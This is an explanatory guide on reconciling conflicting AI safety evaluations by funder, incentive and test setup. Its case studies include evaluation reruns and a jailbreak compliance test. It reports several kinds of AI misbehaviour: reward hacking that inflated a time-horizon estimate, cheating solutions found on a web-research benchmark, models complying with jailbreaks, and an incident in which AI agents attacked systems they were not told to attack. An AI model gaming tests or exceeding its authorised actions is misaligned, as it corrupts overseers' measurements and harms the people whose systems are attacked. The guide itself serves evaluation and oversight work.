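# How to weigh conflicting AI safety evaluations by funder, track record and incentive

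## Who evaluates AI models, who pays them, and why their claims conflict

An AI safety evaluation is a test of an AI model, or a review of the evidence about one, meant to find out what the model can do and what harm could result. Developers, the companies that build the models, publish many of the results in system cards, which are long documents released alongside new models. Non-profit groups, universities, contractors and governments publish others. Reports on the same model often disagree, and the people who produce them have different employers, donors and reasons to hope for a particular answer. A regulator still has to arrive at one estimate and one decision, and doing that well means allowing for who paid, how often each source has been right before, and what each source stood to gain.

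### The evaluators and how they earn their living

An evaluator is any person or body that tests a model or reviews safety claims about it. This includes the developer's own staff, who do most of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays its testers as it pays its other employees, and it depends on sales of the models they test. Nobody outside the company knows those models better, but the company chooses which findings to report. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that although its reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took that sentence as an admission that a long report can be incomplete. The choice also has financial consequences, because investors consider benchmark scores and a company's record of incidents when deciding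 where to invest, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

Contractors such as Booz Allen, an American defence and technology company, evaluate AI systems for clients for a fee. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026) that many existing evaluations look only at performance and leave out matters such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software. He may well be right, but Booz Allen could win business if clients accept his claim.

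Non-profits live mainly on donations, but they differ in which donors they accept and rely on. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the best known, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which would otherwise be a serious expense, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Elizabeth Barnes of METR had earlier described the group as open to employees' donations if they came from outside senior management and stayed below half of its funding. Transluce received 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted gifts, and nothing from either company itself, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, relies heavily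 on one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, which gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

Academics draw university salaries and pay for their projects with grants. A long-running example of their work is Stanford's HELM, a public set of tests that scores many language models in the same way. Taxpayers fund government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes don't need developers' money, but so far they have mostly needed developers' consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes participation as voluntary and limited to a few developers.

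Advocacy groups, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, more often review other people's claims than run tests. The Center is an American digital-rights group that relies on grants and donations. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Advocacy groups have interests too, though these usually conflict with those of the companies.

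The last kind of evaluator is a competitor, though for now this is mostly a proposal. In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Each company would pay for the reviews it conducts and would have an obvious reason to find fault, which might make the testing thorough.

These kinds of evaluator overlap. METR lists the British institute among its funders, so their results are not entirely independent of each other. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' money, gave the non-profit Apart Research $200,000 to test AI models for manipulation on behalf of the European AI Office, the regulator that uses the results. The people who write a test are often not the people who run it, so a single score can have two funders. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the boundary between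 the two roles as sometimes blurred.

### What a model can do, and whether it is safe enough

Evaluators make claims about what a model can do and about whether it is safe enough. A capability claim might be that a model completes 48% of a set of hacking tasks or helps a novice through a laboratory procedure. Whether a model is safe enough also depends on the developer's safeguards, who will use the model and for what, and how much risk is tolerable, which no test can measure.

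Readers easily confuse the limits of an evaluation with objections to the whole testing regime. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes the British institute's warning that its own evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". The essay also argues, more broadly, that testing regimes let developers carry on until somebody proves a particular model dangerous, and that developers should instead have to prove it safe. Statistics cannot settle this second dispute, because two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about who has to prove what.

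Some evaluators try to judge whether precautions are good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' written safety policies against a checklist. OpenAI's policy scored 25% on having outsiders replicate its evaluations, because it promised to work with outside testers only where the company thought deeper testing was warranted, and then only "when available and feasible". Such a grade depends a good deal on the grader's judgement of what a policy should say.

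A developer may also overstate what its model can do while understating what could go wrong, because it wants the model to look powerful to customers and safe to regulators. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that developers have quite skilfully turned mildly frightening capability results to their own advantage. Classifying a developer simply as a source that understates would therefore be a mistake.

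The two kinds of claim meet at a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator has said it will act. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks. If one evaluator measures 48% and another 53%, the first result lets the release go ahead and the second holds it up. The same five-point gap between 20% and 25% would not affect the release. Near a threshold, small choices about elicitation (the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget) can also decide the outcome. Allowing one more attempt at each task might be enough to move the score past 50%. An evaluator with a stake in the result therefore has the most to gain near a threshold from a choice that looks defensible on its own.

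### A map of who paid

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study that gives the most complete account of evaluation funding, traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organizations that ran them and to those organizations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 run by outsiders, or a little over two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some of them take money from developers they help to evaluate.

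Funding for the outside work was also concentrated. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurred significantly more often than would be expected by chance. Even if every funder is scrupulous, evaluators who share one may also share its view of which risks are worth testing, so agreement among four of them is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent evaluators.

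This map of evaluators and funders relies on what they choose to disclose, and its gaps probably make outside evaluators look more independent than they are. Transluce publishes the share of its income that comes from developers' employees, but a group that recorded the same gifts as "individual donors" would appear more independent. Free model access is worth money but is not a grant. Other ties involve no payment at the time of the evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that even the evaluators' own disclosure standard handles several of these poorly: a recent job at the developer, a pending job offer, the hope of an invitation to the next evaluation, and donors who hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These ties are reasons for suspicion, but Bak-Coleman illustrates them with an invented story about a family firm, and they don't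 show that any actual result was wrong.

Better disclosure of funding would still leave another gap. The study started from system cards, which developers write, so an outside evaluation that a developer left out would be missing from the map even if its funder had openly declared the grant.

### Bias and random error

Two reports can disagree because of random error or bias, and the remedies differ. Random error makes the same test give somewhat different results each time it is run. Bias is error that consistently goes in the same direction.

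Suppose a model's true success rate on a test is 50%, and two evaluators each run the test five times. Evaluator A gets 56, 57, 58, 59 and 60%, and Evaluator B gets 42, 44, 51, 55 and 58%. A's results have little scatter, but they average 58%, a bias of eight points. B's results have a lot of scatter but no bias, since they average 50%. A reader who doesn't know the true rate will be tempted to trust A because its results agree with each other.

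More testing rescues only B. If *b* is an evaluator's bias, *s* the typical scatter of a single run and *n* the number of independent runs, then the expected squared error of the average is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

More runs shrink the second term but don't change the first. For A, *b* is 8 and *s* is about 1.6, so the typical error is 8 points after either five runs or a hundred. For B, *b* is zero and *s* is about 6.9, so the typical error falls from 3 points after five runs to 0.7 after a hundred.

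If a third evaluator, C, uses A's test script, shares A's donor and reports 57%, the average rises from 54% for A and B to 55% for all three, which is further from the truth. Averaging cannot remove shared bias, an error that most or all sources make in the same direction. This is perhaps the most worrying kind of error in this field, because so few funders fund the outside evaluators.

Opinion pollsters use the term "house effect" for the amount by which one polling firm's (or "house's") results regularly differ from those of other firms measuring the same thing. In the example, A's results are eight points above B's. A house effect is measured against other sources, so it differs from bias, which is measured against the truth. If every evaluator's results were eight points too high, all would be biased but none would show a house effect.

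Calibration applies to sources that state probabilities. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. An evaluator who says that a model "probably cannot" do something has made a sort of forecast, but it is vague and hard to score.

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one result, such as money, access, employment, a cause or a marriage. Readers can use it to work out where to look for bias and in which direction, but not to determine whether a result is wrong. Evaluators with conflicts can be exactly right, and a badly written script can put a score off by eight points even when the evaluator has no conflict.

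### Why the question became urgent in September 2026

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after one of the victims, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cited the incident in arguing that developers should slow down. As a first step, it proposed that each developer take in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with ongoing access to systems and staff much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once. Within a week, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Musk, had made similar calls, and more than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter demanding that such evaluators be independent. Critics doubted the evaluators'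 independence. Amodei had named METR as an example, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it was not a meaningful check, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

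EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working inside Anthropic by October, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings. In November OpenAI named four embedded assessors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the scheme fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised, partly because the assessors could not read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Regulators will then have more reports to reconcile, most of them written by evaluators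 with some tie to an interested party.

### The order of work

A reader with reports that seem to conflict should first check whether they do. Two evaluators who tested different versions of a model, or gave it different tools, may both be right, and adjusting either result for bias would then add an error. If a real disagreement remains, the reader should list what each evaluator stood to gain or lose, using disclosure standards where they exist and other evidence where they don't.

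A reader can infer the likely direction of a bias from an evaluator's interests, but little about its size. Medicine offers a starting guess, from decades of research on how far funders shift a study's findings and whether the funder still matters once the reader knows the method. The reader can then replace that guess, as far as the data allow, with each evaluator's measured house effect and its record on past predictions. It makes sense to combine the results only after adjusting them this way, into one estimate with an honest range that the reader can compare with the threshold. METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is a case for trying the whole sequence. Regulators can also change how evaluators get paid and what they can see, so that future readers have less bias to correct.

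## Checking that two evaluations measured the same thing

When two evaluations report different scores, such as 48% and 53%, the first step is to find out whether the evaluators ran the same test. Differences in setup account for much of the best-known gaps between published scores.

### Nine things to compare

| Item | How a difference moves the score |
|---|---|
| Model version | Outsiders often test an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of a model still in development), which can score higher or lower than the released model |
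| Safeguards on or off | With safeguards on, the model refuses some dangerous tasks, and graders usually count a refusal as a failure |
| Elicitation | Better prompts, tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work in steps) raise the score, sometimes from near zero |
| Attempts allowed | Keeping the best of several tries raises the score; averaging them does not |
| Computing budget | A larger budget lets the model work for longer, which raises the score until it levels off |
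| Task subset | Leaving out hard or unsolvable tasks raises the score; leaving out easy ones, or ones with an unintended shortcut, lowers it |
| Grader | A lax grader accepts shortcuts; an unreliable one misses real successes |
| Definition of success | Partial credit, pass marks and choice of scale give different numbers for identical runs |
| Date | Later testers may have better tools or corrected tasks, and newer models may have seen published answers |

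Some of these differences are easy to overlook. METR's pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1, for example, used an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that the same model may also have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it.

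Safeguards can change what an evaluation measures. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, on chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, and both got 70–75% of the questions right. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. An evaluator who tested only knowledge would call the models equally dangerous, while one who tested compliance would call GPT-4o more dangerous. Developers' reports differed in the same way. Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, while Google reported on Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place.

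Extra attempts are easy to misjudge. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 65%. But the formula applies to one task at a time. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others also averages 10%, and its score stays at 10% after ten tries. Converting a one-try score into a ten-try score therefore requires the results for each task. Which score is more useful depends on the danger. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again, but a novice with ten versions of a laboratory procedure may not know which one is right.

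### Meta's hacking tests, run again by Google

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. The best model scored 0.05 out of 1 on one group of tasks, and Meta concluded that such models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". Meta had given each model a whole source file but no tools, and had asked for an answer with no room for reasoning.

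Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, first repeated Meta's test with Meta's own prompt and got similarly low scores. They then gave the models space to reason, a code browser, a debugger and a way to run scripts. They tested these additions only as a package, but they varied the number of tries separately, so readers can distinguish the two effects. On the group of tasks where the best score had been 0.05, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with Meta's prompt and one try. Twenty tries raised that to 0.20, but all of those successes earned only partial credit. With the package, it scored 0.71 in one try and 1.00 in ten.

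The prompt's wording also affected scores. Meta did not tell the model that it had to exploit a memory error. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence to the prompt explaining this, the score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, given tools and twenty tries, rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

A second group of tasks required the model to crash a program. A more reliable crash detector raised GPT-4 Turbo's one-try score from 0.16 to 0.32, with no change to the model or the prompt. Careful checking can also lower a score. With tools and twenty tries, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76, but some of the tasks had an easy solution that Meta had not intended, and the score fell to 0.55 once Glazunov and Brand removed that solution.

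Glazunov and Brand reproduced Meta's low scores before changing anything, so Google's competition with Meta is little reason to discount their rerun. They also agreed with Meta surprisingly often about the models of the day, which they thought still needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Meta's conclusion may have been about right for 2024, but Meta's test gave very little support for that conclusion.

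### Three gaps that are harder to explain

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks for AI models. On its usual scale, 0 is the solution the model starts from and 1 is an expert's solution. In its early 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that the model averaged 0.24 on a modified version of four of the tasks, and that an older model, the second release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 0.21. METR had earlier reported 0.51 for the older model on the same four tasks.

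*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a critical post from 2025, attributed the gap mainly to weak elicitation by Anthropic. That may be right, but other explanations are hard to rule out. Anthropic had modified the tasks and said that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. On one task it had only four runs to average. The way METR counted attempts could also matter. For its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR used a scaffold that makes several attempts and keeps the best. If the 0.51 came from a similar rule, that would explain part of the gap. The post conceded that its author had not looked into how METR reported its results. The cause of the gap has to stay undecided, but the case is still a useful warning about how large such differences can be, because the 0.30 gap between the two evaluators was ten times the improvement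 from the older Claude model to the newer one.

Google DeepMind produced an even larger gap on its own. It first reported about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists an average RE-Bench score of 0.73 and concludes that the model had not reached the company's threshold for research ability. The score rose almost fivefold while the developer, and presumably its interests, stayed the same. A reader comparing Google's 0.73 with Anthropic's 0.24 could easily conclude that Gemini was three times as good at research, when much of the difference may have come from how each company calculated its score.

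Labels don't always make clear how many attempts a model had. The same model card describes Gemini's scores as single-attempt unless otherwise indicated, but it has a note on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, saying that Google's scaffold generates several solutions and lets the model choose among them. A later table in Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* lists the two results separately, with 59.6% for a single attempt and 67.2% for multiple attempts.

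The third gap involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. At least four items on the checklist differed or may have differed. OpenAI had tested a different version of o3, probably with a stronger scaffold and more computing power. It may also have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a newer set of 290.

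The funding understandably made people suspicious. Epoch AI had disclosed it only when OpenAI announced o3, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions under an unwritten promise not to train on them. But Epoch AI, which had taken the money, published the lower score, and the differences in setup could account for the whole gap. The episode is a good reason to disclose who can see a test's answers, but it is weak evidence that either score was false.

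### The same problems in 2026

The scores in these cases are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which draws on METR's published logs, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 0.97. That figure counts each run as a success or a failure, so it isn't on the same scale as METR's 0.51, but it does suggest that the benchmark has little room left to show improvement.

Setups still affect scores in much the same ways. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a given reliability. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Two reports could cite the same runs and give estimates that differ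 by a factor of two, depending on whether they counted those successes.

The computing budget mattered just as much when Britain's AI Security Institute raised it from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in tests of simulated network attacks. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which describes both cases, recommends that evaluators report such a score as performance at that budget, not as the model's ceiling. OpenAI has a stake in how others test its models, and the playbook also recommends that they include a run with its own Codex software. But the advice on budgets would tend to make OpenAI's models look more dangerous.

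Changing the grader can also make very little difference. In March 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered a score on BrowseComp, a web-research test, from 74.72% to 74.01% after a better cheating detector found nine more improper solutions. A reader can't assume that a known difference in setup is big enough to explain a gap between two results unless someone has measured its effect, preferably on the same model and similar tasks.

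### How often scores diverge and setups go undisclosed

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model, 94 of 181 groups of scores (51.9%) diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold. Among all combinations with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% diverged, so the rate depends heavily on which comparisons one counts. The threshold ignores random error, so some of the divergent scores may differ only by chance.

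Disclosure was worse. Of the results, sorted by model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Every result from tests of AI agents lacked a description of the evaluation plan and its limits. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and developers 0.0%, so the setup a reader has to ask about will usually be the developer's.

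By November 2026, the live version of the collection, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, covered 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 78% of them had at least one undisclosed setup item. Divergence between parties was 21%. These numbers are not evidence of improvement since the June paper. They look better, but the coalition counted different things against different totals in the two sources.

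Longer reports have similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed each part of the work. The average was 1.15 for the test procedure but 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, which include whether safeguards were on and how much computing power the evaluators had.

### Weak elicitation, where method and interest meet

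Under-elicitation means testing a model with less effort than a capable user would make. This flaw in method can benefit a developer that hopes to release a model, because it lowers the score on a test of dangerous abilities. The developer might leave out a debugger, allow only one try, or stop improving the prompts as soon as the score is safely under the threshold. Each choice saves money and is easy to defend. The developer can then truthfully report that the model completed 20% of the tasks in its setup, so checking the report for false statements won't reveal the problem.

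This can happen without anyone intending it. A team that gets a strangely low score on a benchmark it plans to advertise will look for a bug, but it has less reason to look when it gets a strangely low score on a bioweapons test.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it instead averaged over the tries and reported 23% on 42 hard programming tasks, against a threshold of 50%. The older rule would have given the same score or a higher one. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* criticized the choice but acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed. However, the same system card describes repeated work on the prompts and gives the model between 5 and 30 tries at its hacking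 tasks, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have skimped on all of its testing. Meta's case is clearer because, according to the same post, its next version, CyberSecEval 3, listed the lack of tools and of room to reason as a limitation and then used the old method again.

Outside evaluators under-elicit too, often because they have little time or money, so a weak test does not by itself reveal a motive. An evaluator that wants an alarming result may instead be tempted to give the model a budget no real attacker would have, or to adjust the prompts on the same tasks whose results it reports. The international network's guidance calls the second practice one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests holding back 20–30% of the tasks for the final score.

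According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the abilities of likely misusers. The standard is sensible, but a regulator can enforce it only if developers disclose what they did.

A high score that survives checks for cheating, leaked answers and faulty tasks shows that the model can do the work, while a low score shows only that it failed in one setup. Suppose one evaluation did little to draw out the model's abilities and reported 20%, while a sound one reported 60%. The 60% is a better estimate of what the model can do at its best than the average of the two, though even 60% may be too low.

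### Deciding whether a conflict remains

The last explanation to rule out is chance. If an evaluator runs *n* tasks once each and the model succeeds at a share *p* of them, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For scores of 48% and 53% on 100 tasks each, the standard error is about 5 points per score and about 7 for the difference, so chance could easily produce the 5-point gap. On 2,500 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the gap probably has another cause. This calculation treats the two sets of tasks as independent samples. If both evaluators used the same tasks, comparing results task by task is a more sensitive test.

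Two evaluations really conflict if the evaluators make the same kind of claim, the gap between their results is more than about twice its standard error, and nothing on the checklist can account for it. An item can be ruled out if the two setups match on it, or if somebody has measured its effect and found it too small to explain the gap. If an undisclosed item could plausibly explain the gap, the reader can't yet tell whether the conflict is real. Most published results leave something out, so this should be a common outcome on a first pass.

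The next step is to ask the developer exactly which model version it tested, what state the safeguards were in, which settings it tried and dropped, and whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. The outside evaluator should state the limits on its access, which company hosted the model, and which runs it threw out for cheating, with the scores before and after removing them. Both should provide results for each task with full logs. A regulator's access rules determine how much of this it can require.

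If the documents don't settle the matter, each side can run a small sample of the disputed tasks with the other's setup. If the outside evaluator reproduces the developer's score with the developer's setup, the disagreement came from the difference in setups. If not, the cause is probably the model version or the grading, which the two sides can check by exchanging transcripts and scoring each other's runs. If one side refuses to take part, the reader should record the conflict as unresolved, keep both scores and note the setup used for each.

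## Recording what each evaluator stands to gain or lose

If evaluations still conflict after the reader has compared their setups, the reader needs to know which way each evaluator might lean. It helps to write this down before reading the results, because nearly every evaluator in this field has some tie that a critic could object to, and people look harder for such ties when they dislike a finding. If the reader already knows the headline result, a colleague who hasn't seen it can write this down instead.

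### What goes into the record

An interest record lists one evaluator's ties and the result each tie favours. Most entries record who pays the evaluator, who gives it access to models, who might hire its staff, or what it campaigns for. Each entry also needs a date, an amount where there is one, and the document it came from, so that others can check it.

The purpose of a grant matters as well as its size. General support makes an evaluator depend on the donor, while a grant for a named project also gives the donor some say over what gets measured. Epoch AI publishes every donation of $70,000 or more, often with its purpose, so a reader can see that Coefficient Giving paid $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres.

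Access is harder to value. Gyges points out that the free tokens METR accepts are the main product AI companies sell, and that METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling them. Gyges doesn't think METR would ever do that, so the resale value is a poor measure of METR's tie to a developer. A better measure is how much of METR's work would stop if the developer withdrew the tokens. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for the period it covers, but a company's credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the company can withdraw them.

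Institutes named on a joint report may have done different parts of the work. The same study examined three joint tests by the international network of government institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but it had no documented part in running any model. A record for such a report should focus on the institutes that ran the tests and set the scoring rules.

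The relevant facts about staff are where they worked recently and where they may want to work next. Barnes has written that METR competes directly with AI companies for researchers, while the companies' pay is rising steeply. An evaluator's employee who might take a job at one of these companies has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Beliefs are the hardest entry to fill in. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists political and ideological conflicts among the problems that still need research. Payments leave records, but a reader usually has to infer beliefs from mission statements and donors' stated causes. METR's beliefs are fairly easy to infer, because it says on its website that loss of control over AI could happen and commits to publishing evidence that helps the world avoid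 catastrophic mistakes. People who hold that view may look harder for danger than others do. They may also be right, so the entry should record only which finding would please them.

The best model for this kind of record is the disclosure statement in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper that ranks projects for protecting AI systems. Several of its writers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments. The statement lists the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, such as standards for security testing. It also discloses that two of the writers own shares in the company and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. The research organization RAND gave the statement to the paper's reviewers and asked them to check whether the method could have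 favoured the parties with conflicts of interest. Most disclosures only name the employer, but this one also shows readers which conclusions to doubt and at what stage the interest could have affected them.

### The expected direction of each tie

| Evaluator | What it stands to gain or lose | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, on a test it advertises | Customers, investment, prestige | Overstates capability |
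| Developer, on a test tied to a safety threshold | Delay, costly safeguards, regulation | Understates capability and risk |
| Developer testing a rival's model | The rival's customers | Overstates risk |
| Contractor paid by a developer | Fees and repeat work | Reassures the client, while finding enough to justify more testing |
| Non-profit that relies on developers' access | Invitations, free model use, staff's job prospects | Softens criticism of developers that let it in |
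| Non-profit or philanthropy founded to reduce AI risk | Donations, influence, being proved right | Overstates risk |
| Advocacy group | Attention, supporters, new laws | Overstates the harm it campaigns against |
| Academic | Publication, citations, grants | Favours striking results, alarming or dismissive |
| Government institute | Budget, ministers' approval, national industry | Lenient on domestic models, harsh on foreign ones |

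These are guesses from incentives, and they give no sizes. An evaluator may also resist its incentives completely.

Developers take up three rows because their interest depends on what the test is for and whose model it covers. Curi reports that parts of today's evaluation system grew out of efforts to market new models through coding benchmarks and mathematics tests. A company wants a high score on those, but it wants a score under the threshold on a test of whether its model can help make a weapon. It may want either result on a test of programming ability, which helps sell subscriptions but also counts as evidence that a model could speed up AI research, which several developers treat as a danger. The record should therefore have an entry for each claim, since a single entry for "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" would be wrong about half the time.

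Safety philanthropies and the groups they fund have the opposite incentive, because an organization founded to study AI's dangers loses part of its reason to exist if AI turns out to be less dangerous than its donors feared. Advocacy groups are in much the same position, and an alarming report brings them press coverage that a reassuring one doesn't. A group can produce a run of true but alarming reports without being dishonest, if it keeps testing until it finds something and then publishes.

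METR belongs in two rows because its mission gives it a reason to find that AI is dangerous, while its dependence on access gives it a reason to find that the company it is visiting behaves well. These incentives don't cancel out, because METR could act on both in a single report by concluding that the technology is alarming and that this developer is handling it responsibly. Of the conclusions an embedded non-profit might reach, readers should check this one most carefully.

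Academics have weaker ties to developers, but journals and readers prefer surprising results. A paper showing that a model deceives its users will get more attention than one showing that it mostly doesn't, and so will a paper showing that a famous model fails at a child's puzzle. Academic results are therefore probably biased toward large effects, but the reader can't predict the direction of the bias without knowing what would count as surprising.

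Evaluators who write about evaluation have interests too. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent checks should cover companies that use AI as well as those that build it. Co-author Rumman Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could win work if legislators agreed.

### A government tests a rival country's models

Government institutes answer to ministers who usually want their country's AI industry to do well. In September 2025 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models it used for comparison. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives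 more often.

The Center is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 had directed the Center to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Eric Hartford, who trains openly available models, replied in a blog post, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that the report was a political attack and had found no backdoors or spyware.

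Hartford's objection applies most strongly to Lutnick's reading of the report. A model that complies with jailbreak attempts is a poor choice for some uses, but that is a different fault from spying on its users. The objection weakens the 94% figure much less. An interest of this kind can easily affect which questions an institute asks, and American models were always likely to do better on a test for Communist Party narratives. The jailbreak result is easier to check, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and rerun the test. A reader's record for the Center should show a tie that favours harsh findings about Chinese models, and note that it matters more for the choice of tests than for the individual scores.

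### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators have tried to standardize disclosure themselves. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organizations, released a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which ends with a checklist. Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum. METR's staff contributed to the standard, according to a progress report by METR (2025), and METR now fills in the checklist for its own reports. The record should note that evaluators helped write the rules that define their independence, though this is common enough in a young profession.

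The standard requires that the developer of the system under test have no organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly state potential conflicts of interest. The checklist asks about specific ones, including shares held by a competitor and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Much of the rest concerns whether the evaluator could do the job properly. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, the evaluator needs at least open-ended freedom to query the model, and ideally a view of its internals. It also needs enough time and computing power to explore, and the final say over scope, methods and how to present the results.

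The AI Evaluator Forum wrote in its open letter of September 2026 that embedded evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on what they find. It also wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, or do other significant business with them. The Forum cited AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard.

A ban on contingent payment rules out the crudest arrangement, a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't cover an evaluator who gets a flat fee this year and hopes for another next year. The letter's requests for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report seem meant to address this.

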